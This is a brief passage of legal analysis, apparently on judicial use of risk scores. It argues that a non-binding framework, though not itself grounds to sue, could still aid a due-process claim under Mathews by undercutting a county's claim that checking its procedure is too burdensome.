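None of the three examples concerns a judge reading a risk score. A defendant also can't sue on the ground that a court ignored the framework, but the framework could still be useful in a lawsuit under *Mathews*. If other courts had followed such guidance at modest cost, a county would find it harder to argue that checking its own procedure was too burdensome.
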